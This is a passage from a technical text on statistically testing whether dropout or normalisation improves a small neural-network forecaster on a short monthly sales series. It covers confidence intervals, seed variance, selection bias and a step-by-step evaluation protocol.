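Dropout seems to reduce the error by 6%, but the three differences have a standard deviation of 5.3, so their mean has a standard error of 5.3/√3, or 3.1. With three values, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 4.3 standard errors, which runs from −16 to +10. The data are therefore compatible with either a large gain or substantial harm. If later years showed the same average difference and spread, the shop would need about 15 test years for the interval to exclude zero.

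More seeds would hardly help. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and τ the standard deviation of the true difference between years. With K test years and S seeds per rate and year, the standard error of the average difference is

√(τ²/K + 2σ²/(KS)).

If σ is 1.5, which is 3% of an MAE of 50, and τ is 5.2, which fits the table, the standard error over three test years is 3.2 with one seed, 3.1 with five and 3.0 with a hundred. Twelve test years with one seed each would reduce it to 1.6, but the shop doesn't have that many. Ebrahim and colleagues had the same problem with real data, and dropped a standard test of forecast accuracy because three cut-off dates per series left it without power.

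Trying many settings makes this problem worse. Suppose the shop compares 12 equally good settings, and chance moves each average MAE independently with a standard deviation of 2.2, which gives the difference between two settings the standard error of 3.1 found above. The setting that scores best will look, on average, about 3.5 units better than it is, or 7% of an MAE of 50. Choosing between statistical models also adds error. On 24 simulated values from three simple ARIMA processes, automatic ARIMA had an error 10% to 14% higher than a version given the correct form of the model.

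### A test for one short series

A forecaster can still run a useful test, as long as it is small and the plain network wins ties. For ten years of monthly sales, it could go like this:

1. Set aside months 109–120 and do not look at them until the end.
2. Use three cut-off dates. Train on months 1–72, 1–84 and 1–96, and forecast the following 12 months each time. With a look-back of 24 months, this gives 37, 49 and 61 training windows. Rescale the data using only the months before each cut-off.
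3. Score the seasonal naïve forecast, exponential smoothing and ARIMA on the same three years. If no network beats them, stop here and use the best of them.
4. Train a small network with p = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, each with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. Try two learning rates for each combination, because batch normalisation often works best at a higher one. Keep the network's size and weight decay the same throughout.
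5. Repeat every run with five seeds. That makes 18 settings × 3 cut-offs × 5 seeds = 270 runs, or about 23 minutes at five seconds each. Record the forecasts after 20, 50 and 100 passes, which tests early stopping without extra runs.
6. For each setting, score the individual networks and also the average of the five forecasts. The MAE of the average forecast can never exceed the average MAE of the five networks. A dropout rate that helps single networks may not help their average.
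7. Compare each setting with the plain network (p = 0, no normalisation) year by year. Keep dropout or normalisation only if the average improvement is clearly larger than its standard error and no single year accounts for it.
8. Retrain the chosen setting and the best statistical method on months 1–108, and score both once on months 109–120.

If the forecaster chooses the settings without using the last year of data, the error on that year is a fair test of the choice. A single year can reveal a bad failure, such as a forecast far less accurate than repeating the previous year's sales, but it can't show which of two similar settings is better. If the forecaster sees the result and then tries another dropout rate, that year is no longer an independent test.

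The rule in step 7 will sometimes reject a dropout rate that really helps. This is hard to avoid with three test years, and the plain network is easier to maintain.

A retailer can average the differences over a thousand products, but a warm winter or a recession affects many products at once. If the differences have a correlation of 0.1 between products, a thousand products give about as much information per year as ten independent ones. The retailer's answer would be much more reliable than the shop's, though it would cover only three years of economic conditions.
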